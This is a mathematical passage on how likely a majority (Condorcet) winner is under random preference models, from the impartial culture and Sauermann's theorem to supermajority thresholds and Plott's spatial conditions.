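A group might try to avoid the problem by making alternatives harder to reject, for example by requiring four votes out of five for the same rival instead of a simple majority. Hwang and colleagues in effect studied this question, though their alternatives are database records and their voters are criteria such as price and distance. The records score independently on each criterion, which is the uniform-numbers model again.

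If only a unanimous preference for a rival can eliminate an alternative, the number of survivors grows without limit as the list of alternatives gets longer. With five voters, about 426 of 10,000 alternatives survive on average, and about 956 of 100,000. But if all votes except one are enough to eliminate an alternative, the expected number of survivors tends to zero for any fixed group. Even a rule that requires 99 votes out of 100 would therefore almost certainly eliminate every alternative if the list were long enough.

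That may take an extremely long list, though. In simulations by Hwang and colleagues, requiring four votes out of five left an average of 4.8 survivors among 10,000 alternatives and 3.6 among 100,000. With eight voters and a threshold of seven, the average was still rising over the same range, from about 227 to 386. For a group of moderate size and a list that people could compile, a high threshold does leave at least one survivor, but it may leave hundreds to choose from.

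For a general threshold of q votes out of d, Hwang and colleagues state that the expected number of survivors is at most of order n^(1−d/q). Setting d = 2k−1 and q = k gives n^(−(k−1)/k), the same exponent as in Sauermann's theorem. This upper bound appeared eleven years before the theorem, in a single line of a paper about databases. Sauermann proved that the chance doesn't fall any faster than this and found the constant for every k. The two constants agree for three voters because two votes are both a majority of three and all votes except one.

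### When some options are better than others

Sauermann points out that groups of friends usually agree on a holiday rental. They rarely would if the theorem described real groups. Some rentals are better than others, so the friends' rankings should favour those, which should make a winner much more likely than in the impartial culture. Their tastes also have some structure, since a person who loves the beach will probably rank most beach houses highly.

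Liu and colleagues examined the first of these points. In their paper, the alternatives are possible answers from a language model, and the voters are the people who rank them. They use the Luce model, in which every alternative has a positive weight. A voter picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then picks each later choice in the same way from the alternatives that remain. Equal weights give the impartial culture. They proved that if the weights stay between two fixed positive bounds as the number of alternatives grows, the chance of a winner still tends to zero with the same exponent, up to logarithmic factors.

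So some difference in quality does not ensure a majority winner. Suppose one rental has weight 10 and 999 others each have weight 1. Each friend prefers the better rental to any particular rival with probability 10/11. With three friends, a given rival beats it by majority with probability 31/1331, or about 0.023. On average, about 23 of the 999 rivals beat it, and one such loss prevents it from being a majority winner.

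A standout rental has a reasonable chance of winning only if its advantage grows with the length of the list. If its weight is w times that of an ordinary rental, its numbers are roughly w times smaller. With three friends, those numbers need to be around 1/√n, so w must be around √n. Among 10,000 rentals, one that is 100 times as attractive as each of the others would be the majority winner with probability of only about 0.3.

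## What happens when both voters and alternatives are many?

Sauermann's exponents approach −1 as the number of voters, m, grows, which suggests that with a very large electorate the chance of a winner falls roughly like 1/n, where n is the number of alternatives. This doesn't follow from the theorem, which keeps m fixed. May's double limit gives the answer, because it makes the electorate infinite before n grows.

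### Strength and noise

For an unlimited electorate, the probability that a winner exists is

n ∫ Φ(y)ⁿ⁻¹ e^(−y²)/√π dy,

where y runs over all real numbers and Φ(y) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below y. Caizergues and colleagues credit this formula to May.

We can derive it from the random numbers between 0 and 1 that Sauermann used. If a voter gives alternative a the number x and ranks the lowest number first, the voter prefers a to a random rival with probability 1−x. Counting +1 for each rival ranked below a and −1 for each ranked above it, a's average score is 1−2x. Since x is uniform, this average has variance 1/3. Adding the averages over all the voters and dividing by √m gives a nearly normal variable, also with variance 1/3. This variable is the strength of a, or S_a, and measures how high the voters place a on average.

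The margin of a over b, also divided by √m, then splits into three parts:

M_ab = S_a − S_b + E_ab.

The last term is noise, the part of the margin that the two strengths don't explain. The margin has variance 1 and the two strengths account for 2/3 of it, so the noise has variance 1/3, the same as each strength. The noise is uncorrelated with the strengths and with the noise in other contests, so it is independent of them in the limit, where everything is jointly normal.

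This reproduces the correlations of the impartial culture. The margins of a over b and of a over c share only S_a, so their correlation is 1/3. The margins of a over b and of b over c share only S_b, which enters with opposite signs, so their correlation is −1/3. Margins with no alternative in common have correlation 0. A joint normal distribution with mean zero is determined by its variances and correlations, so strengths plus noise describe the limit exactly.

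Alternative a wins if S_b − E_ab is below S_a for every rival b. Given S_a, these n−1 conditions are independent. Each S_b − E_ab has variance 2/3, twice the variance of S_a. If we rescale so that the larger variance is 1, S_a becomes a variable y with variance 1/2 and density e^(−y²)/√π. Given y, a beats each rival with probability Φ(y), and all of them with probability Φ(y)ⁿ⁻¹. Averaging over y and multiplying by n, as before, gives the formula.

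With three alternatives, the integral is the chance that y exceeds two independent standard normal variables. The differences between y and each of these variables have variance 3/2 and covariance 1/2, so their correlation is 1/3 and the formula again gives Guilbaud's 0.9123.

Without noise, the strengths would put all the alternatives in order and there would never be a cycle, while without strengths every contest would be an independent coin toss. Strength and noise are both sums over the same voters and grow at the same rate, so a larger electorate doesn't bring us closer to either extreme. The standard deviation of the alternatives' win rates is 0.245 with five voters and levels off at 0.233 as the electorate grows.

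### How fast the chance falls

To evaluate the integral for large n, substitute u = n(1−Φ(y)), which is roughly the number of rivals that we would expect to beat an alternative of strength y. The integral becomes

√2 ∫ (1−u/n)ⁿ⁻¹ e^(−y²/2) du, with u running from 0 to n.

The first factor is close to e^(−u), so only moderate values of u matter. For these, y is far out in the tail of the normal distribution, where the density e^(−y²/2)/√(2π) is approximately y times the tail probability 1−Φ(y), or yu/n. There y is also close to √(2 ln n). Putting these together gives

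√2 × √(2π) × √(2 ln n)/n × ∫ u e^(−u) du = √(8π ln n)/n,

because the last integral is 1. For 100 alternatives this is about 0.11.

There is also an exact formula. Integrating by parts turns the original integral into

2√π × μ(n+1)/(n+1),

where μ(N) is the average value of the largest of N independent standard normal variables. For three alternatives, μ(4) is about 1.029, which gives 0.912 again. This is why Ruben's article of 1954, which was about the largest and other ranked values in normal samples, could supply probabilities for voting theory. The table compares the two formulas.

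| Alternatives (n) | Chance of a winner, unlimited electorate | Leading term, √(8π ln n)/n | Chance multiplied by n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.511 | 0.761 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 0.088 | 0.108 | 8.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.0115 | 0.0132 | 11.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.0014 | 0.0015 | 13.7 |

The leading term converges slowly. It is 22 percent too high for 100 alternatives and still 11 percent too high for 10,000.

Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari (2005) report in *Condorcet Winner Probabilities* that May found a rate of 1/n for this double limit. The last column of the table grows like √(ln n) rather than approaching a constant, so the rate is not exactly 1/n, but the growth is slow enough that 1/n is a fair summary.

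The strengths give a quick explanation of the 1/n. The strongest of n alternatives is usually about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average. That isn't enough to win, because noise is likely to reverse at least one of its n−1 contests. A winner typically needs a strength of about √(4 ln n) standard deviations, or 1.41 times as much. Apart from logarithmic factors, a given alternative is that strong with probability 1/n², so the chance that at least one of the n is that strong is about 1/n.

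Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari found May's proof hard to follow and looked for a simpler one. They integrated by parts and applied the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the integral of a product by the integrals of the two squares, to show that the chance of a majority winner is at most a constant divided by √(2n+1). They print the constant as 2π√2, about 8.9, but their steps give 2√π, about 3.5. For 100 alternatives, the printed bound is 0.63 and the corrected one is 0.25, while the true value is 0.088. The bound proves that the chance tends to zero, but the chance actually falls nearly as fast as the square of the bound.

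They also proved that each added alternative lowers the chance in an unlimited electorate, a case of Kelly's conjecture that Kim and Shin proved for finite odd groups in 2026. After integration by parts, the chance is

√2 ∫ y e^(−y²/2) [zⁿ − (1−z)ⁿ] dy, with z = Φ(y) and y running from 0 to infinity.

Adding an alternative lowers the expression in square brackets by z(1−z)[zⁿ⁻¹ − (1−z)ⁿ⁻¹]. For every y above zero, z is more than one half, so this amount is positive when n is at least two. The integral therefore gets smaller.

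### When voters and alternatives grow together

The integral applies to an infinite electorate. For a finite number of voters m much larger than n⁴, Pittel proved that the chance of a winner is at most √(ln n) × ln ln n / n, apart from constant factors, plus an error of n²/√m from the normal approximation.

The main term of this bound is consistent with the integral and too large by a factor of only ln ln n, about 2.2 for 10,000 alternatives. Pittel also reports a bound of (ln n)^(3/2)/n that Élie de Panafieu communicated privately, which is also consistent with the integral and exceeds the true rate by a factor of ln n.

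The abstract of Pittel's paper states a much stronger bound, n^(−ℓ) + n²/√m for every fixed ℓ. This can't be right when ℓ is 2 or more. If m grows fast enough, the second term becomes negligible, and the chance would have to fall at least as fast as 1/n². But the integral shows that it falls only like √(ln n)/n.

The theorem gives the rate at which the chance of a winner falls only when the error term is smaller than the main term, which requires m to exceed roughly n⁶/ln n. With 100 alternatives, that is about 200 billion voters, far more than there are people. With 100 alternatives and a billion voters, the error term n²/√m is about 0.32, more than three times the chance of a winner. For electorates between n⁴ and n⁶/ln n, the theorem shows that the chance tends to zero but not how fast. It does not apply to electorates that grow more slowly than n⁴, and Pittel leaves open whether the condition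 can be relaxed.

Kim and Shin show that adding two voters to an odd group always lowers the chance of a majority winner. The chance for any odd group of three or more therefore lies between the large-electorate limit and the value for three voters. For 100 alternatives, these bounds are 0.088 and about 0.26. Both bounds tend to zero as the number of alternatives grows, so the chance for odd groups does too, however the number of voters grows.

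The same is true when the number of voters is even. In a group of 2k voters, a majority winner has at least k+1 votes in every contest, so it still wins if one voter leaves. The chance of a winner is therefore no higher than with 2k−1 voters. With two voters and n alternatives, it is 1/n.

If m tends to infinity, however slowly, it eventually passes every odd number. The chance of a majority winner therefore eventually falls below each of Sauermann's rates, whose exponents approach −1. For odd electorates, the large-electorate limit prevents the chance from falling faster than 1/n, so it is 1/n multiplied by a factor that grows more slowly than any power of n.

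The remaining question is how large this factor is when m grows with n but stays below about n⁶/ln n. The formula √(8π ln n)/n is probably accurate well before m reaches that bound. For symmetric sums like these, the normal curve usually remains accurate out to t standard deviations once the number of terms is well above t⁴. Here t is of order √(ln n), so m would only have to be well above (ln n)², which is about 21 for 100 alternatives. This is a heuristic argument, not a proof.

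### Choosing a small committee

A group that can't find a single winner might settle for a shortlist. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning in the Limit*, studied how well a small committee of alternatives can do in the impartial culture. They defined two standards:

- A committee is α-winning if, for every outside alternative, at least a share α of the voters prefer some member of the committee to it. Different voters may prefer different members.
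- A committee is α-dominating if, for every outside alternative, there is a single member that at least a share α of the voters prefer to it. Different outsiders may face different members.

In one model, the number of voters is fixed and the number of alternatives grows without limit, as when a limited number of people rate the items in a huge online catalogue. The number of voters must be large enough for the chosen α and committee size s. An α-winning committee of s members then exists with high probability if α is below 1 − 1/s, and the probability tends to zero if α is above it. For α-dominating committees, the threshold is 1/2 − 1/(2s).

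The table gives these thresholds and the ones that apply when the list is fixed and the electorate grows instead.

| Members (s) | α-winning, many alternatives | α-dominating, many alternatives | α-winning, many voters | α-dominating, many voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 4/5 | 2/5 | 5/6 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 9/10 | 9/20 | 10/11 | 1/2 |

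The zeros in the first row mean that, when the list of alternatives is long enough, none can be expected to get even a small share of the votes against every rival. As Hwang and colleagues found for database records, every alternative then has, with high probability, a rival that all the voters, or all except one, prefer to it.

The reason lies in the product of the numbers that the voters give an alternative. Apart from logarithmic factors, no alternative on a list of n has a product much smaller than 1/n. But if we set an upper limit on each voter's number, and the product of the limits is much larger than 1/n, some alternative will meet them all. For any alternative, if we ignore the voter who gives it its lowest number, the product of its other m−1 numbers is at least about n^(−(m−1)/m), which is much larger than 1/n. With those numbers as the limits, some rival has a lower number from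 every remaining voter.

Three alternatives together do much better. Suppose seven friends split into groups of three, two and two, and each group nominates the rental with the lowest total of its members' numbers. An outside rental defeats this shortlist only if four friends each prefer it to all three nominees. The members of a group can't all prefer it to their own nominee, because its total for that group would then be lower than the nominee's. So the four must be two friends from the group of three and one from each pair.

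In a group of g friends, the nominee's numbers are around n^(−1/g). An outside rental gets two votes from the larger group with probability of order n^(−2/3), and one vote from a given pair with probability of order n^(−1/2). Multiplying the probabilities for the larger group and the two pairs gives n^(−5/3), up to logarithmic factors. With n rentals, the expected number that defeat the shortlist is about n^(−2/3), which tends to zero. Lin and colleagues use the same construction for any committee size, and it works as long as an outsider needs more votes than one group has members.

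No other way of choosing the committee can beat the threshold. At least one of the s members is the favourite committee member of at least a share 1/s of the voters. If the committee wins more than a share 1 − 1/s against every outsider, that member's supporters must cast some of those votes. With enough voters, the member would then win at least two votes against every rival by itself, which almost never happens when the list of alternatives is long.

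With many voters and a short list of alternatives, it hardly matters which alternatives are chosen to form a set of a given size. For any set of s alternatives and one outsider, each of the s+1 is equally likely to be a voter's favorite among them, so about s/(s+1) of the voters prefer some member of the set to the outsider. For a pair, even one picked at random, that is about two-thirds of the voters. When the list is very long, even the best pair is guaranteed only about half.

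α-dominating committees are weaker, because for each outsider we can count the votes of only one member. On long lists the threshold stays below one half for every committee size, so no small committee is likely to contain, for every outsider, a member that beats it by majority. To get close to one half, Lin and colleagues look for members whose support rotates. With three members and three equal groups of voters, the first group places the first member very high, the second places it fairly high, and the third may place it anywhere. The other two members have the same pattern, shifted by one group and by two.

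The product of an outsider's numbers can't be much below 1/n either. So an outsider could, for instance, beat all three members among about half of the voters, but it would then lose to at least two of them among the other half. However its support is spread, it loses to at least about one member per voter on average, so some member gets at least about a third of the votes against it.

To show that no committee can do better, they build a rival from the committee's members. For each voter, they pick a member at random and give the rival a slightly better number than that member's. With two members, the rival beats a given member whenever it has copied that member's number, which is half the time, and in about half of the other cases. That leaves the member with about a quarter of the votes. They choose the probabilities of copying each member so that the rival does this well against every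 member at once, and prove that a long list almost certainly contains a real alternative much like it.

The result also limits what can be guaranteed when preferences aren't random, because if a random profile usually has no committee that meets a given standard, then at least one profile has none. For α-dominating pairs, the largest share that we could hope to guarantee in every profile falls from 1/3 to 1/4. For larger committees, it falls from 1/2 − 1/(800s) to 1/2 − 1/(2s).

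The guarantees for α-winning committees are better. Lin and colleagues cite a proof that every profile has five alternatives that together satisfy at least half of the voters against any outsider. They say it is not known whether three are always enough. In the impartial culture, three are enough with high probability when the number of alternatives grows and the electorate is large but fixed, or when the electorate grows and the number of alternatives is fixed. They leave open what the thresholds are when neither voters nor alternatives greatly outnumber the other.

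## Which distributions of preferences make a winner likely or unlikely?

In 1968 Garman and Kamien proposed calling a culture "similar" if a large electorate drawn from it is more likely to have a majority winner than an impartial electorate is, and "antagonistic" if it is less likely to have one. A winner always exists when every voter has the same ranking, but the culture that makes a winner least likely was unknown until 2022.

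A common guess was that the impartial culture makes a majority winner least likely. In 2002 Gehrlein wrote that intuition suggests cycles are most likely when preferences are "closest to being balanced between all pairs of candidates", and judged the claim generally valid. Under the impartial culture, preferences are exactly balanced in this way.

### When the impartial culture is the worst case

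Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003), in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*, proved a version of this claim for three alternatives. Say that *a* weakly beats *b* in a culture if a random voter is at least as likely to prefer *a* to *b* as *b* to *a*. The theorem requires this relation to be transitive in the culture, though not in the sample of voters, so if *a* weakly beats *b* and *b* weakly beats *c*, then *a* weakly beats *c*. Among cultures that meet this condition, none has a higher probability of a cycle than the impartial culture as the number of voters goes to infinity.

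The first step of the proof rules out every culture in which some pair is unbalanced. Suppose that a random voter is more likely to prefer a to b than b to a. By transitivity, the culture must also favour a over c, or c over b. In the first case, one of the two possible cycles requires c to beat a and the other requires b to beat a. Either result would reverse a strict preference of the culture, and the chance of such a reversal tends to zero as the sample grows. The same argument covers the second case. According to Tsetlin and colleagues, if the culture favours one side of every pair by at least ten percentage points, 951 voters are enough to reduce the chance of a reversal to about 0.001 per pair.

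That leaves the cultures in which all three pairs are tied. When voters have strict rankings, only one feature of such a culture matters, namely how often each alternative is in the middle. Let x_a be 1 minus twice the share of rankings that put a in the middle. This is the correlation between a's two margins, which was 1/3 in the impartial culture. Sheppard's theorem then gives the probability of a winner as

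3/4 + [arcsin(x_a) + arcsin(x_b) + arcsin(x_c)]/2π.

The three middle shares add up to 1, so the three correlations do too. The arcsine curve bends upwards for positive values, so the sum of their arcsines is smallest when the correlations are equal. Tsetlin and colleagues show that a negative correlation can't make this sum any smaller. The probability of a winner is therefore lowest when each correlation is 1/3, which gives Guilbaud's 0.912.

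The probability of a winner rises slowly near this minimum. If a is in the middle for 20 percent of voters, and b and c for 40 percent each, it is only 0.917. If a is never in the middle, the probability is 1, because a either beats both others or loses to both.

The theorem also covers voters who are indifferent between some alternatives. In an earlier simulation that gave rankings with ties the same probability as strict ones, the chance of a cycle with a million voters was 0.056 instead of 0.088. The political scientists who ran it took this as a sign that more realistic preferences explain why people seldom observe cycles. Tsetlin and colleagues reply that any departure from the impartial culture, realistic or not, would lower the figure provided the culture is transitive, so producing fewer cycles does not by itself make a model more credible.

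The result holds only in the limit of a very large electorate. In a culture where slightly more than half of the voters have the ranking abc and the rest split equally between cab and bca, voters prefer a to b and b to c by about three to one, but a to c only barely. If abc has probability 0.502, a group of 101 voters has a cycle nearly half the time, because chance decides the contest between a and c. With enough additional voters, a reliably beats c and the cycles disappear.

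Tsetlin and colleagues conjectured that the impartial culture is also the distribution of transitive preferences that makes a majority winner least likely when there are more than three alternatives. They thought a rigorous proof was intractable and argued from symmetry instead.

An electorate drawn from the impartial culture can also be balanced by chance, with every pairwise contest nearly tied. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) shows that, as the number of alternatives grows, the chance of a majority winner then falls to zero much faster than it otherwise would. The normal approximation suggests why. The joint density of the margins is almost flat near zero, so if all the margins are tiny compared with √m, every combination of pairwise results is about equally likely, roughly as in the coin-toss model, where a winner is much rarer.

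### Rotations of a single ranking

Sauermann found a culture in which a majority winner is much less likely than in the impartial culture. The n alternatives have a fixed order, and each voter ranks them in that order from a random starting point, returning to the beginning after reaching the end. With four alternatives, the possible rankings are abcd, bcda, cdab and dabc, each with probability 1/4.

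In this culture an alternative can win only if more than half of the voters rank it first. Consider c in the example. Alternative b comes just before it in the fixed order, so b stands above c in every rotation except the one that starts with c. To beat b, c therefore needs at least k of the 2k−1 voters to have that rotation. Adding up over the alternatives, a winner exists with probability

n^(−(2k−2)) × Σ C(2k−1, ℓ) (n−1)^ℓ, with ℓ running from 0 to k−1,

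where C(2k−1, ℓ) is the number of ways to choose ℓ of the voters.

For three voters, this probability is (3n−2)/n², which is 7/9 with three alternatives. Of the 27 equally likely profiles, only the 6 in which all three voters have different rotations lack a winner, which leaves 21/27 = 7/9. In the impartial culture, the probability is 17/18. The table gives more comparisons.

| Alternatives | Voters | Rotations of one ranking | Impartial culture |
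|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.778 | 0.944 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.630 | 0.931 |
| 3 | 101 | 0.0008 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.280 | 0.676 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.086 | 0.603 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.030 | 0.26 |

When the list of n alternatives is long, three voters have a winner with probability close to 3/n if their preferences are rotations, compared with 2.78/√n if they are impartial. For 2k−1 voters, the exponent of n is −(k−1) for rotations and −(k−1)/k for impartial preferences. The difference is even larger when the list is short and the number of voters grows, because the impartial probability levels off while the probability for rotations falls exponentially. With three alternatives, every two additional voters multiply the probability for rotations by about 8/9.

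Sauermann also proved that no culture does worse, for any number of alternatives and any odd number of voters. The proof looks only at first places. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the probabilities that a voter's favourite is the first, second, …, nth alternative, and let p(x) be the probability that at least k voters share a given favourite when each voter has it with probability x. Any alternative that k voters rank first is a majority winner, so a winner exists with probability at least

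p(x₁) + … + p(xₙ).

It remains to show that this sum is smallest when every share is 1/n. The slope of p is proportional to xᵏ⁻¹(1−x)ᵏ⁻¹, which increases until x = 1/2, so p curves upwards there. As long as no share exceeds one half, evening out the shares can therefore only lower the sum. If one share exceeds one half, the sum can be at a minimum only if all the voters' favourites come from just two alternatives. But the sum is then 1, its maximum, because one of the two must have a majority of first places.

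When the shares are equal, the bound matches the formula for rotations. Other cultures with equal shares, including the impartial culture, are more likely to produce a majority winner because they also allow compromise winners, which are impossible under rotations.

Sauermann's theorem is compatible with the theorem of Tsetlin and colleagues because the rotations violate the latter's condition. A random voter prefers each alternative to the next one in the fixed order with probability (n−1)/n, and prefers the last to the first with the same probability. The culture is therefore already a majority cycle, and a large sample reproduces it. However, Sauermann's theorem refutes Gehrlein's more general claim. The rotations treat all alternatives alike but are far from balanced, since with 100 alternatives they favour each one over the next by 99 to 1.

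### Voters who share a reference ranking

In the Mallows model, voters' rankings are noisy copies of one reference ranking. The probability of a ranking is proportional to qᵈ, where d is the number of pairs it orders differently from the reference, and q is between 0 and 1. Theorists often interpret the reference as a hidden truth that each voter perceives with errors. Setting q = 1 gives the impartial culture, and smaller values of q mean fewer errors.

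For any q below 1, the top alternative of the reference ranking, a, is the majority winner with probability tending to 1 as the electorate grows. A voter ranks a above the second alternative, b, with probability 1/(1+q), which is more than one half, and a does still better against the others. Caizergues and colleagues worked out how fast the remaining risk disappears. For three alternatives and an odd number m = 2k−1 of voters, a fails to win with probability close to

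√(2/(πm)) × qᵏ/(1−q) × (2/(1+q))ᵐ.

Nearly all of this risk comes from b. With q = 1/2, each voter prefers b to a with probability 1/3, and the probability that 101 voters fail to elect a is only about 0.0003. In a large electorate, every two additional voters multiply this risk by about 8/9. The chance of a winner among three rotations shrinks at the same rate, because both events require an alternative whose expected share is a third of the votes to get more than half.

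A majority winner can also remain likely in the Mallows model when there are many alternatives. However many there are, each voter ranks a first with probability greater than 1−q. If q = 1/2, the probability that a majority of any odd number of voters ranks a first is therefore above one half. Alternatives far down the reference ranking are rarely ranked above a, so adding more of them has little effect. In the Luce model with bounded weights, by contrast, each added alternative has a real chance of being ranked above a.

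### Alternatives on a line

A majority winner can exist even when voters disagree about which alternatives are good. It can be enough that they see the alternatives in the same order along a line, such as tax rates from low to high. Preferences are single-peaked if each voter has a favourite point on the line, called a peak, and likes alternatives less the further they lie from it in either direction. Gehrlein and Fishburn, in *Condorcet's Paradox and Anonymous Preference Profiles*, call single-peakedness the best-known restriction that rules out the paradox.

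With an odd number of voters, m = 2k−1, a majority winner then always exists. If the voters are ordered by their peaks from left to right, the kth is the median voter, and this voter's peak, p, is a majority winner. The median voter and the k−1 voters after them all have peaks at p or further right. Moving from p to any alternative x on its left takes each of them away from their peak, so all k prefer p to x, and k is a majority. The same argument with the first k voters shows that p beats every alternative to its right.

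This proof doesn't use probabilities, so the peaks may lie anywhere and the voters may influence one another. The argument also applies to any three alternatives, so there can't be a cycle among those below the winner.

Single-peakedness is a strong restriction, though. Of any three alternatives, no voter can rank the one that lies between the other two last. The rankings abc, bca and cab of the basic cycle put each alternative last once, so no line fits all of them. A single-peaked ranking puts one end of the line last, one end of what is left second to last, and so on, so a given line allows 2ⁿ⁻¹ rankings of n alternatives. For ten alternatives, that is 512 of about 3.6 million possible rankings.

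Winners tend to be more frequent when more voters fit one common line, even if not all of them do. Gehrlein and Fishburn describe this finding from earlier work by Niemi, who measured how many voters in an impartial profile fit such a line.

### Unequal blocs of voters

In the impartial anonymous culture, which Gehrlein and Fishburn studied in 1976, every anonymous profile is equally likely. An anonymous profile records only how many voters have each ranking. This model drops the assumption that voters draw their rankings independently.

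With three voters and three alternatives, there are 56 anonymous profiles. Only two are cycles, one in each direction, so if all 56 are equally likely, a winner exists with probability 54/56, or about 0.964. The two cyclic profiles are more likely in the impartial culture, because three different rankings can be assigned to the voters in six ways, while a single shared ranking can be assigned in only one. The anonymous model therefore gives more weight to profiles in which one or two blocs of like-minded voters dominate.

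For any odd m and three alternatives, Gehrlein and Fishburn found that a winner exists with probability

(15/16) × (m+3)² / ((m+2)(m+4)).

The probability of a majority winner falls to 15/16, or 0.9375, as the electorate grows. This model is equivalent to picking a culture uniformly at random from all possible cultures and then drawing each voter's preferences from it independently. In a very large electorate, the voters' preferences closely match the culture they are drawn from, so about one in sixteen of the possible cultures of three alternatives must be cyclic. These are the cultures that Tsetlin and colleagues exclude.

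A majority winner is more likely in the anonymous model than in the impartial culture, but the difference shrinks as alternatives are added. *The Likelihood of a Condorcet Winner in the Logrolling Setting* (Gehrlein, Le Breton and Lepelley, 2017) gives large-electorate probabilities of 0.838 in the anonymous model and 0.825 in the impartial culture for four alternatives, and about 0.58 in both for eight. This is probably because each margin in a randomly chosen culture is a sum over the n! rankings of the n alternatives. When n! is large, these margins behave like normal variables with the same correlations as in the impartial culture.

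### Bills that voters judge separately

Gehrlein and colleagues were mainly interested in legislatures that vote on several bills. With two bills, X and Y, a legislature can pass both, only X, only Y, or neither. A voter's preferences are separable if their opinion on each bill doesn't depend on what happens to the other. Of the 24 possible rankings of these four alternatives, 8 are separable. With three bills there are eight alternatives, and 96 of their 40,320 rankings are separable.

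Each bill has a majority for or against it, and only the package of these majority positions can be a majority winner. But this package may lose to one that differs on two or more bills. Suppose that one legislator opposes X, supports Y and cares mainly about X, while a second opposes Y, supports X and cares mainly about Y. A third supports both. If they vote on each bill separately, both bills pass by two votes to one, but the first two legislators would prefer that neither pass. They can get this result by trading votes, which is called logrolling.

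Separability is a strong restriction, but it has only a small effect on the probability of a winner. For two bills and a large electorate, it raises the probability from 0.825 to 0.833 when all the permitted rankings are equally likely, and from 0.838 to 0.875 in the anonymous version. For three bills, Gehrlein and colleagues estimated 0.59 by simulation, which is too close to the unrestricted 0.585 to establish a difference.

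With two bills, the probability of a majority winner is exactly 5/6. Each voter chooses between the majority package and its opposite based on the bill they care about more. The margin between these packages therefore has correlation 1/2 with the margin on each bill, while the margins on the two bills are uncorrelated. The voters who care most about a bill can easily lean against the majority position on it, and in one case in six this defeats the majority package.

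### Raising the threshold for a victory

A group could also change the rule so that a beats b only if more than a share τ of the voters prefer a to b. Each voter's ranking can agree with at most n−1 of the n steps in a cycle of all n alternatives, so cycles become impossible once τ reaches 1−1/n. That threshold is two-thirds for three alternatives and 90 percent for ten.

Balasko and Crès (1997), in *The Probability of Condorcet Cycles and Super-Majority Rules*, asked whether a much lower threshold would make cycles rare. They chose the culture uniformly at random, as in the anonymous model with an infinite electorate, and proved that the probability of a cycle is at most

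n! × ((1−τ)/0.4714)^(n!).

The fraction is below 1 when τ exceeds 0.5286, and the exponent n! then makes the bound fall rapidly to zero. They concluded that cycles are rare for thresholds above 53 percent.

MacIver (2017), in *How likely are Condorcet cycles in supermajorities?*, pointed out that the bound is useless for short lists of alternatives, because at a threshold of 54 percent it is greater than 1 for three, four and five alternatives. In MacIver's simulations of three alternatives, about 6 percent of cultures had a majority cycle, and about a quarter of those still had one at 54 percent. The threshold had to be 59 percent for three alternatives and 57 percent for four to bring the chance of a cycle below one in a thousand.

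Tovey (1997) raised a more basic objection in *Probabilities of preferences and cycles with super majority rules*. As the number of alternatives grows, cycles become rare for every threshold above one half, but only because the group hardly ever prefers one alternative to another, which Tovey calls a "disappointing reason". At a threshold of exactly one half, the probability of a cycle tends to 1.

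This happens because, in a random culture with many rankings, the share of voters who prefer a to b is almost always very close to one half. That share is the total weight of half of the n! rankings, and its standard deviation is 1/(2√(n!+1)), which is 19 percentage points for three alternatives but only 0.7 for seven. The table shows the effect at a threshold of 54 percent.

| Alternatives | Balasko and Crès's bound on the chance of a cycle | Chance that one of a given pair beats the other |
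|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.2 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 13.3 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 6.4 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 0.00002 | 0.03 |
| 7 | about 10⁻⁵⁰ | about 10⁻⁸ |

The bound is informative only with six or more alternatives, and with six the rule already leaves 97 percent of pairs undecided. With seven, there is almost never an alternative that beats another under the rule, so there is no cycle but also no winner, and the group still has to choose among all seven.

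## When does a majority winner exist if the alternatives are points in a space?

When alternatives lie on a line, preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, the median voter's favourite is always a majority winner. Many decisions involve more than one issue, such as a budget that sets spending on both defence and health. The median argument then usually fails, because the voter in the middle on one issue may not be in the middle on another.

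### Voters with ideal points

In the spatial model, every policy is a point in a space with one dimension for each issue. Every voter has an ideal point and, in the simplest version, prefers whichever of two policies is nearer to it. Economists call these preferences Euclidean. To find the winner between policies x and y in a plane, we can draw the line that crosses the segment between them at its midpoint and at right angles. Voters on either side of this line prefer the policy on their side, and voters on the line are indifferent.

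A policy is unbeaten if no other policy beats it by majority. With an odd number of voters, m = 2k−1, an unbeaten policy x is also a majority winner. If x failed to beat some policy y, at least k voters would like y at least as much as x. All of them would strictly prefer the midpoint between x and y to x, so the midpoint would beat x. With an even number of voters, an unbeaten policy may tie with others.

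In a more general version of the model, each voter has a smooth utility function, which assigns a number to every policy. The gradient of this function at a policy x points in the direction in which the voter's utility rises fastest. With Euclidean preferences, it points directly toward the voter's ideal point. The gradient is zero at the ideal point.

### Plott's conditions

Charles Plott's *A Notion of Equilibrium and Its Possibility under Majority Rule* (1967) gives conditions for a policy to be unbeaten. The conditions apply to a policy x in the interior of the space, where policy can move in any direction. A voter gains from a small enough step if the step makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with the voter's gradient, and loses if the angle is more than 90 degrees.

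Suppose there are m = 2k−1 voters, so it takes k votes to defeat x. Choose a direction that is not at right angles to any nonzero gradient. Every voter with a nonzero gradient then gains from a small step either in this direction or in the opposite one. If x is unbeaten, at most k−1 voters gain from each step, or 2k−2 in all. Since there are 2k−1 voters, at least one must have a zero gradient, which normally means that x is that voter's ideal point.

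If there is exactly one such voter, the other 2k−2 must split equally between any step and its opposite. As the direction of the step turns, a voter changes sides when that direction passes through a right angle with the voter's gradient. The split stays equal only if another voter changes sides the other way at the same moment, which requires a gradient in exactly the opposite direction. So the remaining voters must form pairs with opposed gradients.

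The pairs are also enough to prevent a small step away from x from defeating x by majority vote. No step benefits both members of a pair, so at most k−1 voters gain. Ruling out distant proposals as well requires that any voter who prefers a distant policy to x also gains from a small step towards it, which is true of Euclidean preferences.

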